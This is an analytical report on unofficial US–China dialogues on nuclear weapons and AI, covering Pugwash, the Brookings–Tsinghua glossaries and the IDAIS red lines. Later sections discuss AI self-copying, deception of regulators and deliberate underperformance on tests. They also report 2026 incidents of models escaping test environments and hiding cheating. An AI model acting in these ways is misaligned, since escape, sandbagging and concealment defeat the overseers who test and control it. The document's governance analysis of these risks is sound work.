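Pugwash is therefore a narrower precedent than its reputation suggests. The Americans arrived with their idea already worked out, and the meetings helped Soviet scientists understand and accept it at a time when Soviet leaders had other reasons to want a deal. Pugwash is also the most famous success in the field, so it indicates how well such talks can go rather than how they usually go. Rani defends choosing it by arguing that a few big successes may account for most of the value of Track 2.

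### American and Chinese experts on nuclear weapons

American and Chinese scientists began their own exchange on arms control in 1988, through a committee of the US National Academies and a counterpart group in China. It was still running in 2020, according to Yao Yunzhu, a retired PLA major general who contributed to *Taking Stock*, a review of these contacts edited by Roberts (2020). The two countries' nuclear weapons laboratories also exchanged visits in the 1990s, until a congressional committee accused China of stealing American secrets. A conference series sponsored by the State Department ran from 1998 to 2016.

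The most substantial dialogue, a Track 1.5 series, began in 2004 to pursue what Donald Rumsfeld, then defence secretary, called mutual "demystification". Experts, officers and officials held 22 meetings over 15 years, half in Beijing and half in Hawaii. The Pentagon's Defense Threat Reduction Agency spent about $5 million on the series, or roughly $230,000 a meeting.

Santoro and Gromoll (2020), in *On the Value of Nuclear Dialogue with China*, describe slow progress in the talks. Santoro helped to organise them and Gromoll was a State Department official, so they write as insiders. In the early years, the Chinese participants arrived with stilted talking points, especially on Taiwan. The same people had to meet for three to five years before they trusted each other enough to speak openly, and agreeing on basic terms took four or five years. To the Chinese participants, "deterrence" suggested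 blackmail, and they looked alarmed when an American spoke of strengthening it.

Attendance followed the same course. The first Beijing meeting had 29 participants, and later ones had about 80. Officers from the force that operates China's land-based nuclear missiles stayed away at first. From the late 2000s they sat silently along the back wall, and eventually took seats at the table and presented papers. Retired officers came before serving ones. The AI dialogues have no publicly known equivalent.

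The Americans learned things they could not have read anywhere. In 2008, Chinese participants revealed that Beijing had held a high-level review of its promise never to use nuclear weapons first and decided to keep it. They also argued among themselves, in front of the Americans, about how large a force China needed. Yao writes that the American team eventually stopped questioning whether the no-first-use policy was genuine, though it still doubted that the promise would hold in an extreme case. The group also listed possible confidence-building measures, including some for cyberspace and outer space.

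Yao lists AI among the new technologies on the agenda, but Li Bin of Tsinghua University, another contributor, recalls that apart from missile defence these technologies received little or no attention.

Roberts believes that the dialogue informed American policy, partly by letting officials float ideas, and helped new appointees learn the subject quickly. His own career is an example of how people can carry ideas from such talks into government. He attended most of the meetings and was the Pentagon official responsible for nuclear and missile defence policy from 2009 to 2013. In 2010, the Obama administration's review of nuclear policy emphasised strategic stability with China. Roberts does not credit the dialogue with this emphasis, and he complains that American policy failed to adapt to what the meetings had revealed.

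Some of the information went out of date. Chinese participants repeatedly assured the Americans that Beijing would not seek as many nuclear weapons as the United States. By 2020, Roberts thought the speed of China's build-up cast doubt on the reasoning behind those assurances. The Chinese experts may have described the policy of the day honestly, but they could not bind leaders who later disagreed with it. Guest and colleagues advise AI specialists to be clear from the start about how little influence each of them has, so that nobody feels deceived when a government or company does something else.

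Accounts differ on when the dialogue ended because it stopped in stages. The Chinese hosts did not hold the 2018 meeting in Beijing. The last round took place in Hawaii in May or June 2019, and the missile force did not attend. The American sponsor gave the Chinese until March 2020 to reschedule and then formally closed the series.

Academics from both countries met once more in Beijing in the autumn of 2019. In June 2024, Reuters reported that a small group had met for two days in a Shanghai hotel that March, in the first unofficial US–China nuclear talks in five years. Santoro, who organised the American side, told Reuters that the Chinese participants were convinced that China could win a conventional war over Taiwan without using nuclear weapons. This was useful to hear, but the Chinese participants were scholars, analysts and former officers, whose views did not commit Beijing to anything.

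A separate Track 2 dialogue covers the protection of nuclear material from theft and sabotage. NTI's *When Official Channels Close, Track IIs Keep Diplomacy Moving* reports that participants have met several times since 2018, most recently in July 2026 at a training centre in Beijing that the two governments had built together. At that meeting, they agreed that humans must stay involved wherever nuclear facilities use AI. Protecting nuclear material is an easier subject for the two countries than their own arsenals because terrorism threatens them both.

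### Why no lasting official dialogue followed

The United States wanted the Track 1.5 talks to lead to official ones. Pacific Forum's *US-China Strategic Nuclear Relations*, a report on the February 2015 round, has "Time to Move to Track-1 Dialogue" in its title. Presidents George W. Bush and Hu Jintao had agreed on official nuclear talks in 2006. Defence officials met once, at the Pentagon in April 2008, but a follow-up was abandoned after Washington approved arms sales to Taiwan. The Obama administration issued a new invitation, but Chinese participants in the Track 1.5 talks kept replying that official talks would begin "when the conditions are ripe", without saying what the conditions were.

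After Obama and Xi met in California in 2013, many of the Chinese experts told the Americans that they would recommend accepting the invitation. The experts had built a shared vocabulary and taken the proposal home, but Roberts reports that the Communist Party rejected what appeared to be their unanimous advice. One participant told the Americans that Beijing "was not listening to us".

Santoro and Gromoll report how Chinese participants explained their leaders' reluctance to hold official talks. Beijing expected Washington to press for details of its forces, which it did not want to give. It also feared that official talks would put nuclear weapons at the centre of the relationship, as they had been between Washington and Moscow, and saw little sense in discussing stability when the American arsenal was so much larger. The first reason was probably the strongest, because China had long relied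 on secrecy to protect its arsenal.

The US government had little to offer in return. In almost every session, the Chinese participants asked for an American statement accepting mutual vulnerability. Senior members of the American team readily admitted that this vulnerability already existed, but said that no president could announce it to Congress or to allies such as Japan. So the American experts, too, heard a request that their government would not act on.

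The two sides also disagreed about how trust develops. The Americans thought that small cooperative steps between specialists would build confidence that would spread up to leaders. The Chinese held that leaders had to establish trust first, and that cooperation at lower levels could otherwise backfire. They cited the laboratory exchanges of the 1990s, which had ended in accusations of spying. If the Chinese were right, no number of Track 1.5 meetings could have produced the official dialogue that the American sponsors wanted.

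The unofficial talks may even have made it easier for Beijing to refuse official ones. Chinese participants began to argue that official talks were unnecessary because the existing dialogue worked so well. American officials did not accept it as a substitute and threatened to stop funding it. They eventually did stop, but no lasting official dialogue followed, which suggests that the unofficial one had not been the main reason for Beijing's refusal. In *Track-2 and Track-1.5 US-China Strategic Nuclear Dialogues* (2022), Santoro still argued that unofficial talks should work towards official ones and then support them, without becoming a sideshow or a replacement.

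The main difference from Pugwash was the leaders' aims. Brezhnev wanted an arms control agreement with Washington and could accept limits on missile defence without giving up much. Chinese leaders saw official talks mostly as a risk, and experts could not persuade them otherwise.

### Access, candour and the charge of rehearsal

The Track 1.5 dialogue had two main Chinese hosts, one with ties to the PLA and the other with ties to the Foreign Ministry. Such ties help messages from the talks reach officials. When the talks were in Beijing, one of the hosts also took American participants to meet senior generals and diplomats. Guest and colleagues expect Chinese participants in AI dialogues to be closer to their government than the Americans are to theirs, and note that this may limit what the Chinese participants can say. A researcher whose institute reports to a ministry takes a risk by criticising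 the ministry's policy in front of foreigners, and perhaps a greater one if colleagues are listening.

The nuclear talks suggest that the limits can loosen with time. From the late 2000s, members of the Chinese delegation regularly disagreed with one another in the meetings. They spoke more freely in small groups, in role-playing exercises and in the corridors. They also developed a way to signal that Beijing was reconsidering a subject, which was to say that "research was being done" on it.

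American participants could criticise their own government with less fear, but they were not wholly independent. The Pentagon paid for the series, and organisers consulted officials beforehand about the messages the US government wanted to send. The weakness of such talks is that participants' access to government depends on who is in office. A new president replaces the senior people in every department, so an expert with friends in one administration may have none in the next. Ideas can also lose support when the administration changes. The participants had spent years agreeing on what "strategic stability" meant, but Donald Trump's administration dropped the phrase soon after he took office in 2017.

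The Chinese side faced most of the practical obstacles. From about 2018, Chinese participants had trouble getting American visas, and officers at American airports harassed some of those who did travel, according to Yao. Washington had also imposed sanctions on the PLA's equipment department and its chief. These measures had other purposes, but together they made it harder for China to send senior people to Hawaii. The Americans then gave the lack of senior people as a reason for closing the dialogue.

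Critics of such meetings object that participants only rehearse official positions that are already public. Plenty of evidence supports this. Exchanges on Taiwan became a ritual that both sides got through before moving on. In the last years of the dialogue, Chinese participants made arms control arguments that Roberts says had not changed since the 1990s.

The usual reply is that even rehearsed statements can be informative to people who have heard them before. After a decade of meetings, the Americans could tell when their counterparts were more anxious or angrier than usual, and Santoro and Gromoll say that this gave early warning of what worried Beijing, such as American missile defences in Japan and South Korea. The repeated meetings also helped the Americans see where their message was failing. American officials had long said that their missile defences were too small to stop a large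 attack and so did not threaten China. Chinese experts explained that even small defences mattered because China planned to retaliate with only a few missiles.

This reply works better for the Americans than for the Chinese, because Washington publishes long reviews of its nuclear policy and argues about them in public, while Beijing releases very little. Santoro and Gromoll conclude that China got more information from the dialogue, but that the United States got information that was harder to find elsewhere. They helped run the dialogue, so one would expect them to think it worthwhile. A sceptic could fairly answer that although the Americans understood Chinese objections to missile defence much better by 2019 than in 2004, their government had not changed its policy to meet them.

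## What have the dialogues on AI and national security produced?

The Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue opened in October 2019, a few months after the last round of the Track 1.5 nuclear series in Hawaii. As in that series, agreeing on terminology and moving beyond prepared statements was slow work. Fu Ying led the Chinese side and John Allen led the American side. Allen, a retired Marine Corps general who had commanded international forces in Afghanistan, was then president of Brookings.

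The teams kept their first three rounds, in Beijing, in Munich and online, confidential for over a year. Fu and Allen (2020) then described the agenda in *Together, The U.S. And China Can Reduce The Risks From AI*. The experts had asked whether some targets should be off limits to AI weapons, how humans should oversee such weapons, and what norms the two countries might promote abroad. They had also considered limits on training data, since an enemy who corrupts the data could make a weapon mistake civilian targets for military ones.

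Both teams agreed that AI weapons should comply with the laws of war and operate under appropriate human oversight. These points committed neither side to much, because the laws of war already apply to every weapon. The Chinese team also wanted a five-level scale, from semi-automated to fully automated weapons, to help define the human role at each level. Four years later, *Opportunities in Dialogues Regarding AI* (Xiao and Zhu, 2024) still listed such a scale as a direction to explore.

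By April 2024, Brookings had reported another shared understanding, that humans must control the final decision to use nuclear weapons. Biden and Xi made a similar pledge seven months later.

### Memos, war games and unnamed observers

Before the early rounds, each team sent the other memos explaining how it understood a topic. Chris Meserole told Brookings in January 2025 that the most useful ones described how AI systems fail. If Americans believe that Chinese engineers don't know about these failures, they may expect China to rush unsafe systems into service and feel pressure to cut corners themselves. An accurate Chinese memo on the failures removes that reason for cutting corners. Meserole said the memos helped participants argue against people who wanted to field military AI before it was ready. Neither side has published them.

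The teams also worked through imaginary crises, because there were few real cases of military AI to study. According to Xiao and Zhu, these covered lethal and non-lethal autonomous weapons, autonomous systems in space and the deep ocean, and large AI models that advise commanders in battle. Jacquelyn Schneider, who runs war games at Stanford's Hoover Institution, designed many of the American scenarios. She never specified which country had suffered an accident, so that both teams could treat it as their own problem. In later games, Americans and Chinese played on the same side. Schneider found that the teams sometimes proposed quite different scenarios, which showed what each feared most.

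Some participants and observers were closer to government than the label "Track 2" suggests. Xiao and Zhu write that the two institutes invited official observers and sent summary reports to government departments. CISS's interim report on the dialogue (2024) lists two retired senior colonels from the PLA's National Defense University on the Chinese team, along with "a few important team members who prefer not to be identified". On the American side, a researcher from the Pentagon's National Defense University helped moderate a session in Bali in June 2024, according to CISS (2024).

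That Bali round took place a month after the official AI talks in Geneva. The experts spent part of it discussing what the governments should take up next, and they recommended more contact between technical specialists. Michael Sellitto, a manager at the American AI developer Anthropic, spoke in Bali and chaired a session on ranking AI risks in Munich the following February, according to CISS's summary of the twelfth round (2025).

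By late 2025, the subject had widened from weapons to AI systems in general. In Dubai that November, participants worked through two scenarios, a threat from non-state actors and an AI system behaving inconsistently, and discussed how AI and nuclear weapons interact, according to CISS's notice of the thirteenth round (2025). In Munich in February 2026, they concentrated on loss of control and misuse. The change probably reflects the technology as much as diplomacy, since today's publicly available chatbots did not exist in 2019.

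### Two glossaries, not one

The dialogue's most substantial product is a pair of glossaries. Xiao Qian said that a joint glossary of nuclear terms had encouraged the teams. The five permanent members of the UN Security Council, all nuclear powers, published it in 2022 after ten years of difficult discussion. The AI teams settled for an easier approach, in which each wrote its own definitions and the two institutes published them separately.

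Accounts differ somewhat on how far the teams agreed. According to CISS, the Chinese proposed 64 terms and the Americans 42, and 25 of these reached "joint interpretation". Xiao and Zhu call this a consensus on 25 terms. According to Brookings, the teams only compared the definitions that their governments' agencies had published and did not look for shared ones. The published texts support the Brookings account, because the two sides often define the same term differently.

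"Autonomous weapon" is an example. The American team copied the Pentagon's definition, which covers any weapon that, once activated, can select and attack targets without further action by an operator. It applies even if the operator can still intervene. The Chinese team, in CISS's *Interim Findings on Artificial Intelligence Terms* (2024), copied a paper that Beijing had submitted to the UN in 2022. This paper divides autonomous weapons into acceptable and unacceptable ones. An unacceptable weapon must have at least five features:

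- It carries enough force to kill.
- No human intervenes at any point in its mission.
- Nobody can stop it once it has started.
- It kills regardless of conditions and targets.
- It learns and expands its own functions beyond what humans predicted.

A drone that circles over a battlefield, identifies a tank and attacks unless its operator calls it off is an autonomous weapon under the American definition, but China's "unacceptable" category excludes it because the operator can stop it. The category also excludes nearly every weapon an army would want to buy, since few commanders would accept one they could not switch off. A treaty based on that category might therefore leave both arsenals unchanged. The teams compared the two definitions but did not reconcile them. Xiao and Zhu report that the teams also continued to disagree about how autonomy differs from intelligence.

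The teams could not copy a definition of "meaningful human control" from official texts. CISS notes that the phrase is not an official military term in China and comes from scholars' papers. The American team used a definition by two scholars, Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre, as Brookings acknowledges. That definition requires operators to make conscious decisions, to know enough about the target, the weapon and the situation to act lawfully, and to be properly trained on a tested weapon. The Chinese definition requires a person to confirm at critical points, such as when verifying the target and just before the strike.

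A missile that searches for a warship after launch could meet the American standard if the officer who fired it knew which ships were in the area, but it would fail the Chinese standard if nobody confirmed the ship it found. The Chinese experts were therefore stricter than the Americans about control, although their government defines forbidden weapons very narrowly.

The definitions of "loss of control" are closer. Both include humans losing the ability to oversee an AI system. The Chinese entry, in CISS's *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part II)* (2025), also includes a system that fails to pursue the goals humans intended, which could describe an ordinary malfunction. It also counts the spread of knowledge about nuclear, biological and chemical weapons through AI models, which Americans usually call misuse. If the governments promised to report "loss of control" to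 each other, Beijing might expect reports of a terrorist using an American chatbot, while Washington was thinking only of a system that evades its operators.

Li Qiang, the military lawyer who wrote the Chinese entry, found no established definition of the term in Chinese writing on AI. He suggested borrowing from the law on when a state controls an armed group. A state has "overall control" if it supports the group and organises or plans its operations, but "effective control" of an act only if it ordered that act. By analogy, a company might have overall control of an AI agent without effective control of everything the agent does. According to Tsinghua CISS, the teams were still clarifying the term in Munich in February 2026, six weeks after the date on Li's entry.

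The American team also set numerical thresholds for some dangers. It defined a catastrophic risk as the risk of an event that would permanently harm at least 20 per cent of a country's population, or leave at least half of its infrastructure or habitable environment unusable. An existential risk meets the same thresholds for the whole world. Many writers reserve "existential" for human extinction or a collapse from which humanity never recovers, so the term could cause misunderstanding even between Americans.

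The experts' own definitions are the more valuable part of the glossaries, because anyone could have looked up the official ones. But the experts' definitions also have the least authority. Brookings states that none of its definitions is official and that government policy will replace them.

### Proposals for military AI and synthetic media

Members of both teams have published proposals in paired essays, each under its writer's own name. In *Steps toward AI governance in the military domain*, published in November 2025, Sisson divided an AI military crisis into four phases: initiation, action, effect and response. For example, an error in an unmanned vessel's steering software could cause it to ram a warship and kill sailors, and the warship's navy would then have to decide whether to shoot. Rules on testing could make the error less likely, and a communication channel set up in advance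 could limit the response.

Governments cannot regulate every possible failure at once, so Sisson looked for a way to decide which to address first. The usual method is to multiply an event's probability by its seriousness, but nobody can reliably estimate the probability of an AI crisis. Governments could instead count the scenarios in which a type of system might cause trouble, or start with the systems closest to entering service. Sun Chenghao of CISS preferred the second approach, but would also monitor newer systems because an immature technology can suddenly come into use.

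Colin Kahl replied that the two armed forces could exchange documents about how they test AI, notify each other of exercises with drone swarms, and require a human to authorise any use of weapons in peacetime encounters. He also suggested they could pledge not to use AI to interfere with each other's nuclear command systems. Sun's suggestions included advance notice of AI deployments, which Beijing and Washington might find harder to accept than notice of exercises.

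Kahl acknowledged that such measures are difficult to verify because the same hacking software can sit on civilian and military networks, and an observer cannot tell by looking at a drone whether it runs on AI. An inspector would have to examine the software, which neither military would allow. Most of Kahl's measures avoid this problem by relying on notification or restraint, but they depend on each government keeping its word. Sun added that "human control" can be a formality if the person who approves an attack has no real opportunity to intervene.

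Xiao Qian, replying to the same essay, argued that rebuilding basic trust was the only workable path. Chinese participants in the nuclear talks had said much the same to Americans who wanted to start with small technical steps. But Qi Haotian of Peking University, writing about misuse by terrorists and criminals in the same series, recommended limited projects that would build trust through practice.

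In *AI risks from non-state actors*, Qi was responding to Chan, who proposed common safety guidelines, an exchange of information about attempted misuse, and an emergency line. If one country's AI models refused to help a criminal, common guidelines would make it harder to get that help from the other country's models. Michael O'Hanlon of Brookings doubted that this would be enough. He argued that laboratories and computers are easier to hide than nuclear plants, and that controls will work only if the major powers stop using the same technologies against each other.

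The teams have also made proposals about AI-generated media, such as a fake video of a president announcing an attack. In 2024, Brookings asked the governments how to label synthetic media and which channels to use when a fake from one country starts circulating in the other. Kahl later suggested that neither side use AI to imitate official communications, and that the two agree on ways to verify a voice or text in a crisis.

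In an essay in the 2026 collection by Xiao and colleagues, also published by China-US Focus, Dong Ting of CISS proposed that governments verify suspicious material before responding politically, and that each country's labels for AI-generated content remain readable in the other. She also wanted both governments to publish more authoritative material for chatbots to draw on. Officials in Washington will be suspicious of this last idea and may see it as a way to put Beijing's views into American products.

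### The Thailand talks and the 75 per cent remark

The specialists who met in Thailand in May 2024 had narrower aims than the Brookings teams. They wanted standards for testing military AI and investigating accidents involving it. Two Americans, Jack Shanahan and a former senior official who asked not to be named, described the work to DefenseScoop.

The former official recalled that the Chinese participants preferred to begin with broad principles. To show why principles would not be enough, the group played out a crisis between two invented countries, Green-Land and Blue-Land. In the scenario, one country's weapon hits the other's aircraft and kills the pilot. The first government says its algorithm made a mistake, but the second has no reason to believe it. The explanation is credible only if the first government has already shown how it tests such weapons and what it does when they fail.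 The former official called this "a big eye-opener for the Chinese".

The group had already found that the two sides could easily misunderstand each other. Shanahan said that the Chinese sometimes used a word that translates as "platform" where Americans would say "system". The two sides understood their differences over autonomous weapons only after both had written down their definitions.

The planned standards included rules for investigations after an accident. Neither country would let the other's investigators examine its weapons, so each would have to find the cause of its own accidents and keep the weapon involved out of service until engineers had fixed it. The other country would have to trust the result, though a procedure agreed in advance would give it specific questions to ask.

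The sharpest exchange that either American described was about error rates. When the unnamed "Chinese official" proposed his 75 per cent safety level, the Americans asked whether he really accepted a 25 per cent risk of an accident. He asked what the harm would be, and suggested "One dead American?" Whether or not he was joking, the former American official remembered the moment as "pretty contentious".

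Even if the number was a joke, it shows why the group needed agreed methods. If each use of a weapon carried an independent 25 per cent risk of an accident, the chance of at least one accident in ten uses would be about 94 per cent. At a 1 per cent risk, the chance over a hundred uses would still be about 63 per cent. A safety level also means little unless it specifies what counts as an accident and whether the rate applies to each launch, hour or target. The anecdote is weak evidence of Chinese policy because it is one American's memory of an unnamed man who may not have been serious.

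After the talks in Thailand, the American team planned to discuss how generative AI could be used to make chemical and biological weapons. The white paper on testing published that December may have come out of these talks, since its subject and timing fit, but no public document confirms this.

### What participants claim, and what outsiders can check

The glossaries and essays are public, as are the dates and locations of most of the recent Brookings–Tsinghua rounds. The summaries sent to government departments, the results of the war games and the names of the official observers remain private. Outsiders therefore have to rely mostly on the experts' own accounts of who read their work.

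In July 2026, David Edelman, who directs a project on technology and national security at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, and Ryan Hass, the director of Brookings' China centre, gave a fairly modest assessment of the dialogue's first seven years. Edelman told Brookings that the dialogue rested on mutual interest, because the two governments do not trust each other on AI. He said that unofficial talks could never provide better access than official ones and could, at best, contribute better ideas. Hass called progress "very jagged", with sudden advances after meetings that seemed to achieve nothing.

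Edelman also said he had heard from Beijing that technology was moving faster than even the Chinese government could manage. Americans have long said this about their own government, but he considered the Chinese admission important. Neither man named a US or Chinese government decision that the dialogue had changed. The deniability that Edelman values may prevent them from naming one, but it also leaves outsiders with no example to examine.

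Xiao Qian gave the Chinese view at the Brookings event in January 2025. She believed the dialogue had met its original aims of opening a channel and building understanding and trust among the experts. She also admitted that tension between the two countries had made progress difficult and limited, and that new sanctions had made the meetings harder. The experts are well placed to judge whether the dialogue met those aims, which concern their own relations, but they also have an interest in saying it did.

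Dong Ting, another Chinese participant, said that discussing terms had given the teams "conceptual meeting points" when broader talks were difficult. Lu Chuanying, a Chinese cybersecurity specialist who also took part, thought AI safety was a better starting point than state behaviour in cyberspace had been, because it was more technical. In the earlier cyberspace talks, he said, countries had agreed on norms that nobody could verify and then accused each other of breaking them.

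Hass had found the Chinese experts more sceptical that AI would ever match human abilities in general, an impression common among Americans. In the discussion that day, Lu was sceptical that current methods would lead there, but Xiao said that Chinese scientists argued fiercely about it. Schneider thought that leaders' beliefs mattered more than the right answer, because a leader who trusts a machine's judgement may hand it decisions about war.

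The experts cannot fill every gap in what the two governments know. Schneider told the same audience that nobody in the dialogue could speak for either country's military, and that the United States had published policies on military AI while the group was still waiting for China to publish comparable ones.

The evidence that the dialogues influenced governments is much weaker. The former official in the Thailand group said that Americans could brief old colleagues over a beer, and assumed that intelligence officers attended every meeting and reported on it. The official did not mind, because those reports might get the group's ideas to Beijing faster. Ideas could plausibly reach Beijing this way, but no Chinese document shows that anyone acted on such a report.

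An anonymous participant also told DefenseScoop that without Track 2 talks, AI would probably not have been among the results of the Biden–Xi summit in November 2023. The participant argued that AI was a complicated subject and officials needed to become comfortable with it before recommending it to their leaders. But the leaders had other reasons to raise AI, since ChatGPT had appeared a year earlier and governments around the world were already discussing the technology. The article quotes no officials who prepared the summit and could say whether the unofficial talks made a difference.

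## What have the scientists' dialogues on AI safety agreed?

At each meeting of the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), the participants write a joint statement and sign it by name, so outsiders can see what the scientists agreed. This is seldom possible with the Brookings–Tsinghua or Thailand talks. IDAIS met for the fifth time in April 2026.

The Safe AI Forum runs the series with local partners, such as the Berggruen Institute in Venice and the Shanghai AI Laboratory. The series' own page, *International Dialogues on AI Safety*, says that the Forum takes no money from corporate AI labs. The scientists first met in October 2023, according to *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy* (2023), a notice from CHAI, a Berkeley research centre that helped to organise the meeting. They released their statement later that month, on 31 October, which the series'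 page gives as the date of the meeting.

| Meeting | Main danger | Main proposals |
|---|---|---|
| Ditchley Park, near Oxford, October 2023 | Misuse and loss of control | Registration of powerful models, independent audits, shutdown procedures |
| Beijing, 10–11 March 2024 | Misuse and loss of control | Five red lines, with an international audit of national rules |
| Venice, 5–8 September 2024 | Catastrophes that could come at any time | Emergency plans, proof of safety before release, research on verification |
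| Shanghai, 22–25 July 2025 | AI systems that deceive people and escape control | Red lines that outsiders can verify, with an international body to coordinate |
| London, 17–19 April 2026 | Cyberattacks and biological attacks by criminals and terrorists | Testing before release, limits on access, shared warnings |

### From Ditchley Park to the five red lines

The nineteen people who signed a statement at Ditchley Park believed that AI might threaten humanity's existence within decades. They wanted governments to register models above a certain level of capability, including copies of open-source ones, and to monitor large data centres. They also wanted red lines for AI systems, but did not say where these should be. If a system crossed one, its operators would have to shut it down at once, along with every copy.

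The Beijing meeting drew them five months later. IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) lists five things that no AI system should do or be able to do:

- Copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and assistance.
- Take actions that unduly increase its own power and influence.
- Substantially help anyone to design weapons of mass destruction, or violate the biological or chemical weapons conventions.
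- Carry out cyberattacks on its own that cause serious financial losses or equivalent harm.
- Consistently mislead its designers or regulators about whether it could or would cross any of the other lines.

The other four bans depend on the ban on deception, because a regulator cannot enforce them if an AI system can hide its capabilities.

The scientists wanted to enforce the lines through trade. An international audit would check each country's AI rules, and a country whose rules fell short would lose access to global markets. Washington and Beijing would both have to let outsiders assess their laws, which is a lot to ask when they could not agree to hold regular nuclear talks. The burden of proof would fall on developers rather than regulators, so developers would have to show that their systems would not cross the lines.

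### Emergency plans and verification

By September 2024, governments had held two summits on AI safety, and several had set up AI safety institutes to test models and develop standards. In IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (2024), the scientists in Venice welcomed these steps and described what should come next.

Suppose a company is training a model that begins to do well on tests of pathogen design. Under the Venice plan, the company would already have registered the model with a national authority. The test result passes an "early-warning threshold", a level of ability that suggests the model may be close to a red line. Limited testing is enough below this threshold, but the company must now submit a "safety case", a quantitative argument that would convince the scientific community that the design is safe. The state could require independent experts to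 approve the case before training continues. If the model still caused an emergency, the authority would follow a plan worked out with its foreign counterparts through a new international body.

That plan works between rivals only if each can check what the other reports. The Venice signatories therefore asked for research into ways to verify a developer's or state's claims without exposing its secrets. They mentioned independent audits, software that records what a system has done, and mechanisms built into AI chips. They presented these as research aims, since most were not ready to use.

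The scientists' demand for safety funding weakened over time. In the first two statements, they asked AI developers to spend at least a third of their research budgets on safety. In Venice, they asked for new international funds that would grow to "a significant fraction" of global spending on AI research, without naming a figure.

### Shanghai and London

The Shanghai statement differed from the earlier ones more in tone than in its proposals. As Concordia AI points out, the earlier statements had described the risks as largely in the future, while the Shanghai signatories wrote that some existing AI systems already had the ability and the tendency to undermine their creators' efforts to control them. The signatories asked for safety testing before and after release, research on systems that are safe by design, and "global verifiable red lines". The Ditchley Park signatories had already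 asked for "sufficient human control" in 2023, so Yicai Global's *AI's Rapid Rise Demands Urgent Global Control, Chinese Turing Laureate Says* is wrong to describe the Shanghai statement as the first global call to keep AI under human control.

The London meeting focused on a narrower and more immediate danger. Tsinghua IIIS's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026) reports the meeting's main warning that people with very little technical capacity would gain some state-level cyberattack capabilities within a year. The signatories expected biological misuse to follow more slowly.

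The full text appears in Tsinghua AIR's *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:防范人工智能驱动的攻击行为对社会造成大范围危害* (2026). The scientists wanted legally binding thresholds at which a developer must test a model and delay its release. Trusted defenders would get the model first, so they could fix weaknesses before attackers found them. Companies that make DNA to order would have to screen orders for dangerous sequences. The signatories also named the United States and China as having a particular responsibility for coordination.

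The London text relies mostly on measures each country can take at home, plus some information sharing. It contains no red lines and proposes no global enforcement body. The first statement had already included a regulatory programme, and Venice had the most ambitious plans for institutions, so London was a more modest step. The scientists may have judged that governments could act on a smaller list within the year they thought was left. But in October 2026, about 400 researchers, including Hinton and Bengio, called for an international body to enforce safety standards, according to Reuters' *Around 400 researchers call for international body to enforce safety standards* (2026).

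The London statement's English original and official Chinese translation also differ in places. In English, states should "commit to prevention efforts", while in Chinese they should commit to working together on prevention. The difference in how they define a "non-state actor" matters more. The English footnote covers individuals, criminal groups and other non-governmental entities, whereas the Chinese one covers those who act without a government's authorisation. If a private hacking firm broke into a foreign power grid on a ministry's orders, the English definition could include it, but the Chinese one would not. Governments would need to settle this before adopting the language, since each side could otherwise claim that the other's contractors were or were not covered.

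### Testing one red line: an AI system that copies itself

An AI model is a very large file of numbers and the software that runs it. To copy itself without permission, a model would have to find that file, gain access to another computer, transfer the file and run it there. The Beijing red line forbids the ability to do this, so a government would not have to wait for a model to escape before acting. Testers could put the model in a sealed network, leave its file within reach and count how many of the steps it completes.

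A model that copies itself in a test clearly has the ability, but testers learn much less if it fails. Suppose it succeeds in one attempt out of 1,000. A hundred tests would miss the ability about 90 per cent of the time, and testers would need around 3,000 to have a 95 per cent chance of seeing it at least once. Yet in a million uses under the same conditions, the model would succeed about 1,000 times. It might also do better later with improved tools, or do worse on purpose because it recognises the test. The Venice signatories accepted that testing gives only a coarse understanding of a model, which is why they wanted safety cases as well.

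The red line's wording is also ambiguous. If an engineer tells an AI agent to build a better version of itself, and the agent writes the code and runs the training overnight, a human has approved the project, but it is unclear whether a human has assisted. The self-improvement half of the red line may be the first to cause disputes. Concordia AI reports that Zheng Nanning, a Chinese scientist who had briefed the Politburo on AI, said in July 2025 that AI was already showing a capacity to improve itself. He warned that it could exceed human control once it ran its own training.

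A foreign government would find all this even harder, because it could not run the tests without access to the model. It could test open-weight models, which anyone can download. But nobody can recall the downloaded copies, so the shutdown of "all copies" that the scientists wanted in 2023 is impossible in practice for these models.

Recent incidents may have crossed the red line on cyberattacks. *Tech giants urge global response to AI cybersecurity threats* (Crellin, 2026) reports that AI models escaped from test environments in 2026 and breached several organisations. In September, Bengio said in *Professor Yoshua Bengio's speech at the UN Security Council* that AI agents had launched coordinated cyberattacks and altered their answers to hide cheating. The attacks were autonomous, as the red line requires, but whether they crossed it depends on what counts as "serious" financial loss, and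 the Beijing statement gives no figure.

Specialists are still working on how to define and measure unacceptable AI risks. The Future Society's *Defining and Governing Unacceptable AI Risks* (2026) comes from a closed-door session on the subject in London in December 2025. The Singapore AI Safety Institute's *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), a separate effort by scientists, lists assessing loss-of-control risk as a research topic.

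### How much reached policy

On the second day in Beijing, the scientists presented the red lines to senior Chinese officials and company heads. *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines*, the organisers' account, describes the officials as enthusiastic. A news report reposted in Slashdot's *Chinese and Western Scientists Identify 'Red Lines' on AI Risks* described their presence as a sign of tacit endorsement. The scientists met Chinese officials again after the Shanghai dialogue.

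After the Venice meeting, Zhang Ya-Qin said in *Scientists Call for Global AI Safety Preparedness to Avert Catastrophic Risks* (2024) that many governments, including China's, had used the statements as a reference when making policies and regulations. He is well placed to know, but he co-founded the dialogues and did not name a policy.

The statements may also reach policy through the people who signed them. IDAIS's *Bringing together senior scientists from around the world to mitigate extreme risks* lists signatories including the head of Singapore's AI safety institute, the chair of a European committee on AI standards and Zeng Yi, a member of a UN advisory body on AI. Bengio, who signed all the first four statements, chairs the International AI Safety Report, a review of the evidence on risks from advanced AI. He would probably have raised similar concerns there without IDAIS, so any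 similarity between the report and the statements is weak evidence that the dialogues had an effect.

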